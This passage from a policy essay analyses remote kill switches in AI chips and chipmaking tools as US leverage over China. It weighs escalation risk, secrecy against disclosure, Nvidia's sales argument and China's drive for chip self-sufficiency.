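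If thousands of machines stopped at once, then before considering whether the shutdown was legal, Chinese officials would have to work out whether they were seeing a fault, a sanction or the opening of a war. They could suspect a war because armies often start by disabling an opponent's communications and computers. Washington could reduce the danger by immediately explaining what it had done and where it would stop, but Beijing might not believe it. Warning Beijing in advance would be safer, but it would give Chinese operators time to disconnect the machines.

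Slower measures carry a different risk, which is that a rival may decide to fight before it weakens further. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States and held reserves for perhaps two years. The dwindling reserves gave Japanese leaders a reason to fight soon if they were going to fight at all, and they attacked in December. China's existing AI chips would keep working, so it would not run out in the same way. But if its leaders believed that AI would decide the balance of power and that they were falling further behind each month, waiting would look increasingly dangerous. Capturing TSMC's fabs would not help if the machines in them no longer ran, but China could still attack other targets, including American data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage each other's AI projects, and China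 would have a stronger reason to try after losing its own.

The threat to disable Taiwan's fabs discourages an invasion only while the fabs still work. If ASML or TSMC disabled them early because an attack seemed close, Beijing would have one less reason to hold back.

### Why a threat uses up the switch

A remote shut-off works best when the target does not expect it, because operators who know about it will disconnect their machines, refuse updates and buy from other suppliers. But a threat can only influence people who know about it and believe it. A government therefore has to choose between keeping the shut-off secret for an emergency and using it to bargain. Any proof convincing enough to support the threat would also help Chinese engineers find the mechanism.

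Rough arithmetic shows what each choice gains. Suppose, contrary to fact, that Washington had a switch that could halt every imported AI chip in China, including Nvidia's. By ChinaTalk's figures, at the end of 2025 the country had imported chips equivalent to 912,000 H100s and Chinese chips equivalent to 904,000. Assume that both stocks would double every year if the switch stayed secret, but that imports would stop if China learned of it. After two years, the results would be as follows.

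| | Switch still secret | Switch known from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China, in H100 equivalents | 7.3 million | 4.5 million |
| Share that a shutdown would stop | 50% | 20% |
| Chips left after a shutdown | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |

Secrecy would allow a shutdown to suddenly halve the number of working chips in China, but China would have had 60% more chips to use until then. Disclosure would give up most of that sudden drop but would keep 2.7 million chips out of the country without a shutdown. A government that mainly feared a single dangerous training run would want secrecy, but one that wanted to slow Chinese AI over several years would do better with disclosure, or with an export ban, which achieves the same thing more simply. Disclosure would look worse if Chinese chipmakers sped up in response, which the table assumes they would not.

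The H200s in Hong Kong suggest that something like what the right-hand column describes is already happening. No one has shown that Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch, yet Beijing has kept out a large number of them because it suspects one and wants to protect Chinese chipmakers.

A switch loses more of its value on becoming known if the target can remove it quickly. Unplugging a cable takes minutes, so a remote shut-off that relies on a connection loses nearly all its value. Replacing ASML's lasers, lenses and engineers would take China years, so withdrawing service could remain a real threat long after everyone knew about it. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths has also lasted despite efforts to reduce it. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010, when China restricted exports to it during a dispute over islands. Japan has since invested in mines abroad, recycling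 and stockpiles, but more than a decade later it still bought around 60% from China.

The machines in Taiwan are an exception for another reason. China cannot rewire TSMC's fabs before an invasion, and TSMC does not want to remove the switch, so the 2024 reports about ASML's shut-off did relatively little to weaken it. China could plan to cut the island's cables or seize its engineers before the shut-off is used, but this is still the one case where publicizing a shut-off leaves it largely usable later.

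#### Selling chips to preserve influence

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent 2025 and much of 2026 arguing that the United States should keep selling to China so that China's AI industry would continue to rely on American hardware. His company had a lot of revenue at stake. Free Malaysia Today reports that, by Nvidia's account, its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero in 2025. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

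The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them has some merit. Chinese developers are used to Nvidia's software and have been reluctant to move to domestic chips. When they buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses the sale and the complaints and bug reports that would help it improve its own software. Beijing has refused to let in chips that Chinese companies badly want, which suggests that it also takes the dependence seriously.

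But a chip without a remote-disable switch keeps working for its Chinese owner for years after sales stop, so dependence gives Washington leverage only over future deliveries. American lawmakers also object that the chips speed up Chinese work on weapons and intelligence. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) lends support to this objection by reporting that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. The case for preserving dependence is much stronger for ASML's servicing, where the customer needs something new every few months, and for rented chips, which the owner can take back.

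#### Whether China would seek self-sufficiency anyway

If China would replace foreign suppliers whatever Washington did, disclosing or using a switch would have little downside. Beijing was already pursuing that goal in 2014, when it set up a national fund for the chip industry. A year later, its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. The programme behind the EUV prototype was about six years old when Reuters reported it, so it began well before anyone wrote about a remote shut-off in Taiwan.

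The goal had little effect in advanced fabs until they lost their other options. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance", and that this changed only when export restrictions left Chinese fabs with no choice, according to Daily Sabah. Industry insiders cited by Yicai Global also say the restrictions sped up the development of China's equipment industry. State money had been available for years, but Chinese toolmakers lacked customers willing to put up with their mistakes until the restrictions took effect.

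Export bans probably did far more than reports of hidden switches to drive China's push to replace foreign suppliers, because the bans stopped deliveries. It is hard to find any Chinese purchasing decision that followed from the ASML story alone, but officials did cite security when they turned against Nvidia's chips. A future disclosure would therefore add only modestly to China's efforts in lithography, where it is already trying as hard as it can. It could do more to hurt sales of ordinary American equipment that Chinese fabs still buy by choice, and Nvidia's business in countries that have so far had no reason to look for another supplier.
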